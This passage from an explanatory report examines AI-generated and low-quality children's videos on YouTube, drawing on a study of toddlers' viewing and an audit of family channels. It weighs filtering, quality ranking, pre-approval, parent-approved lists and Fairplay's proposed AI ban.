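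Mass-generated videos can displace better videos in a child's feed, or displace activities away from the screen. At a July 2026 panel, published as the Brookings Institution's *Behind the Screen* (2026), the paediatrician Jenny Radesky argued that a flood of cheap videos takes views from people who worked hard on better ones. Research reviews link better programmes to stronger language skills. Fairplay is more concerned about lost sleep and play. In Woods and colleagues' sample, the typical daily screen time of toddlers who used YouTube was about twice that of those who didn't (1.3 hours against 0.6). Their families differed in other ways, however, so YouTube may not be the cause.

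### What toddlers were already watching

Woods and colleagues provide the best baseline for judging AI videos. They recruited 361 families with two-year-olds in the American Midwest and collected links to the last ten videos each regular viewer had watched on the main YouTube site, for a total of 1,032 videos from 158 children. The viewing histories date from 2022 to 2024, before generated video became so cheap, and the researchers didn't record whether AI had made any of the videos.

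Only 16.7 percent of the videos the researchers could score for educational content taught a clear learning goal in a way that suits toddlers. Another 33 percent did something shallower, such as reciting colours. In 39 percent of all the videos, producers had added flashing effects, random giggles or similar tricks to hold attention. Nearly half offered what the researchers call vicarious pleasure, such as watching somebody else eat sweets or make a mess. About a third were compilations.

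Newer videos had more attention-grabbing features but also scored somewhat higher for education. Children who did worse on tests of self-control did not watch worse videos. This is weak reassurance, because many two-year-olds couldn't finish the tests and the study covered only one point in time. Toddlers from richer families watched somewhat better videos.

The study also found that few children of this age used YouTube Kids. Of 220 toddlers who watched regularly, 175 used only the main site, 20 used only the app and 25 used both. Many of the parents hadn't heard of the app.

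Another audit looked at children who appear in videos rather than those who watch them. *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem* (Wei, Yang and Chen, 2026) sampled videos from 79 family channels and used software to score titles, thumbnails and descriptions for signs of exploitation, such as scripted work, exaggerated distress or exposure of private moments. Within the same channel, videos that used a child's emotions as bait had about 66 percent more views than those that didn't. A video with the highest possible score would be expected to get 4.4 times the views of one with the lowest.

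The scores are rough, because people who checked 107 of the videos disagreed with about a third of the software's warnings. View counts may also reflect what audiences like more than what YouTube promotes. Still, the pattern fits Toy Freaks, the channel YouTube closed in 2017, whose sketches showed two girls in distress. The audit excluded animation, and AI-made videos would avoid harming child performers, since the children in them aren't real. But if distress attracts viewers, farms have a reason to generate it, and small children may watch it.

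### Five kinds of protection

Each of the main proposals puts the work on different people.

| Protection | Who does the work | What it costs in choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering after upload | Software, and viewers who report videos | Very little | Children see whatever the filter misses |
| Ranking by quality | Software that applies written principles | Some channels lose viewers | Poor videos stay within reach |
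| Approval before entry | Paid reviewers | Fewer new videos and a wait for newcomers | Protects only the approved area |
| Parent-approved lists | Parents | The child sees only what a parent chose | Many parents lack the time |
| A ban on AI-made videos | Detection software, and uploaders who disclose | Good AI-made programmes disappear too | Handmade junk stays |

YouTube Kids mostly works by filtering. YouTube called the app a "walled garden" with a curated library in *A decade of building for teens and families* (2026). But it tells parents that nobody reviews what children find through the app's search, which covers millions of videos. Parents can turn search off, which leaves a smaller selection. They can also choose among four viewing modes, three for different age ranges, according to YouTube's *Kids & Teens*.

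On the main site, YouTube relies more on ranking, using the same quality principles it uses for payment. Outsiders can't easily check how much difference these principles make. Half the videos in Woods and colleagues' sample had been online since about October 2021, so they are weak evidence of whether producers improved after YouTube tied payment to quality that November. But the toddlers watched later, when the principles already applied to recommendations, and they still saw few strongly educational videos.

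In the study, nine trained coders agreed closely on specific questions, such as whether a video had a learning goal or distracting effects. They had to drop a question about fast pacing because they couldn't agree on it. Reviewers with a good checklist could probably judge children's videos consistently enough to enforce a standard, even though people often disagree about what counts as slop.

### The case for approval before entry

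Television editors approve children's programmes before they air. YouTube Kids could do the same by admitting a video only after a person had watched it. The obvious objection is the volume of uploads. If 1 percent of YouTube's 20 million daily uploads were for children and each took a reviewer ten minutes, the reviews would take about 33,000 hours a day, or more than 4,000 people on eight-hour shifts. At $20 an hour, the work would cost about $240 million a year.

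But a children's library doesn't need 200,000 new videos a day. If the app accepted 5,000 a day for review, about 100 people could watch them, and they would still review 1.8 million videos a year. Toddlers don't need the latest releases either. At least half the videos in the Woods study were already online before 2022, when the earliest viewing histories begin, so a few weeks' delay for review would have made little difference to most of what the children watched.

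Unlike filtering, approval would hurt farms by limiting how many videos they can submit. A farm that gets one hit from every 500 songs depends on publishing all 500, which would take more than nine years if each operator could submit one video a week. Generating songs for free wouldn't help, because the limit would be the reviewer's time. Operators could still submit through other people's accounts, but each extra account would allow only one more attempt a week.

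Honest newcomers would be at a disadvantage, because they would wait in the same queue and might lose out to famous studios. Small channels suffered most when YouTube cut children's advertising and recommendations in 2020. Channels in languages with few reviewers would also do badly. In 2025 YouTube formed a coalition against low-quality content with nearly 20 children's producers and distributors, including the owner of CoComelon, according to Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026). Established producers have useful experience, but they shouldn't decide which competitors get in. Google's $1 million investment in the AI studio Animaj gives it a similar conflict of interest.

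A bigger problem is that approval for the app would not protect most two-year-olds, because they watch the main site. YouTube could keep unapproved children's videos searchable there but exclude them from recommendations and autoplay. It did something similar with conspiracy videos in 2019, leaving them online but promoting them much less. Excluding Button Rhymes this way would reduce its reach far more than a label would, provided YouTube could recognise children's videos whose operators denied making them for children.

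### Lists that parents make

YouTube Kids has a mode in which children see only what a parent has approved. YouTube says parents can approve individual videos, whole channels or ready-made collections, and change their choices at any time. This is the strongest protection available today because a content farm's videos can't appear unless a parent lets them in.

It is also the most work for families. Watching 50 twelve-minute videos before approving them would take a parent ten hours. Approving a channel is quicker but means trusting somebody else's judgment. Preschool teachers have the same problem. Experts quoted in EdSurge's *AI Videos Are Warping Early Learning, Teachers Say* want them to preview every video and look into who made it.

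The families who rely most on YouTube may have the least time to vet what their children watch. In the Woods study, toddlers were more likely to watch YouTube if their parent was single or had no job, and most of the parents without jobs were presumably at home with the child. Radesky told the Brookings panel that exhausted parents without childcare often turn to YouTube. She suggests that they keep the screen in the living room, without headphones, so that they can hear what comes on. Some parents she works with skip the feed and search for shows they loved as children, which gives them a short approved list that needs little vetting.

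Since January 2026 parents have also been able to limit a child's daily time in the Shorts feed, down to zero. Given where the newspaper found the AI clips, this is probably the most useful thing a parent can do in a minute. But it doesn't stop AI-made videos of ordinary length, and the parent has to know the setting exists.

### Fairplay's six demands

On April 1, 2026, Fairplay sent an open letter to the heads of Google and YouTube, signed by 135 organisations and 102 experts, among them Radesky and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. A week earlier, a California jury had held YouTube liable in a trial over children's addiction to social media. The letter asked YouTube to:

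1. label all AI-generated content clearly;
2. keep AI-generated content out of YouTube Kids;
3. prohibit AI-generated videos that are "made for kids" on the main site;
4. stop recommending AI-generated content to anyone under 18;
5. give parents a switch that turns it off, even when a child searches for it;
6. stop investing in AI-generated videos for children.

The press release says the parental switch for AI videos should be off by default, while Franz told the Brookings panel that it should be on. Both probably mean that children shouldn't see AI videos unless a parent allows them. The switch would help few families if parents had to find it before it protected their children.

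The letter overstates some of its numbers. Besides the 40 percent figure, it describes all the AI-generated Shorts in Kapwing's test as slop. It also says that top slop channels aimed at children earn more than $4.25 million a year. That amount appears to be Kapwing's rough estimate for one channel about a realistic monkey, whose audience isn't obviously children.

Fairplay's main argument, which doesn't depend on those numbers, is that nobody has shown AI slop to be safe for children, so Google should act now. The American Academy of Pediatrics is similarly cautious, advising parents to avoid AI-generated or highly sensationalised videos. Caution makes sense here because a child loses very little by missing a generated song when thousands of older ones are available. The same rule is harder to justify for a 17-year-old, whom the fourth demand would also cover.

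YouTube replied that it already limits AI content in the app to a small set of high-quality channels. The company doesn't appear to have published the list, and journalists had easily found AI videos there two months earlier. It gave Gioino no date for the labels it was developing for the app.

### Does the tool matter, or the quality?

David Lowenstein, a former executive at the American public broadcaster PBS's children's service, told the Brookings panel that what matters is whether somebody designed a video around child development. He said *Sesame Street* and PBS Kids set learning goals before writing scripts, test unfinished material on children and change whatever confuses them. AI could help with this work, for example by adapting a good programme into dozens of languages. The Conversation's *Kids cartoon characters that use AI to customize responses help children learn* describes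 a version of the science show *Elinor Wonders Why*, made by researchers working with PBS Kids, in which an AI-driven rabbit asks children questions and responds to their answers.

The evidence mostly supports Lowenstein. In experiments, impossible events have effects regardless of who draws them, and toddlers were watching many poor videos before AI made them cheap to produce. A ban on AI video would remove an interactive *Elinor* episode but leave the shuffled bus songs. It would also be hard to enforce, because YouTube mostly exempts cartoons from disclosing AI use, and operators who admitted using AI would be the easiest to remove.

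Lowenstein's position that quality matters more than the tool has a practical weakness, which he partly concedes. Viewers can't see the months of research behind a video, and companies that earn money from viewing time have little reason to pay for that research. His position can therefore become an excuse for doing nothing. It is persuasive only if somebody checks the quality, which is again an argument for approval before entry.

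A narrower ban makes the most sense for realistic AI video. These clips are the most likely to confuse children about what is real, and teaching the letter G doesn't require a lifelike giraffe on a diving board. YouTube already requires creators to disclose realistic AI scenes, and its detection software looks for them. Excluding them from YouTube Kids would have few drawbacks and would leave room for good AI-assisted cartoons.

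### What has changed since April

YouTube doesn't appear to have announced any major change to how YouTube Kids handles AI video since the letter, and Oisin found that the main site still had no AI filter in mid-November. The stricter payment guidance of July 2026 doesn't ban AI (Pal, 2026, *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps*).

European rules focus more on platform design. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act. They recommend turning off autoplay by default for minors and basing recommendations less on behaviour such as viewing time. These changes would weaken the incentives behind nursery-rhyme farms, whether or not they use AI. But the guidelines aren't binding in themselves, and they help only when a platform knows the viewer is a child. A two-year-old watching on a parent's phone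 looks like an adult user.
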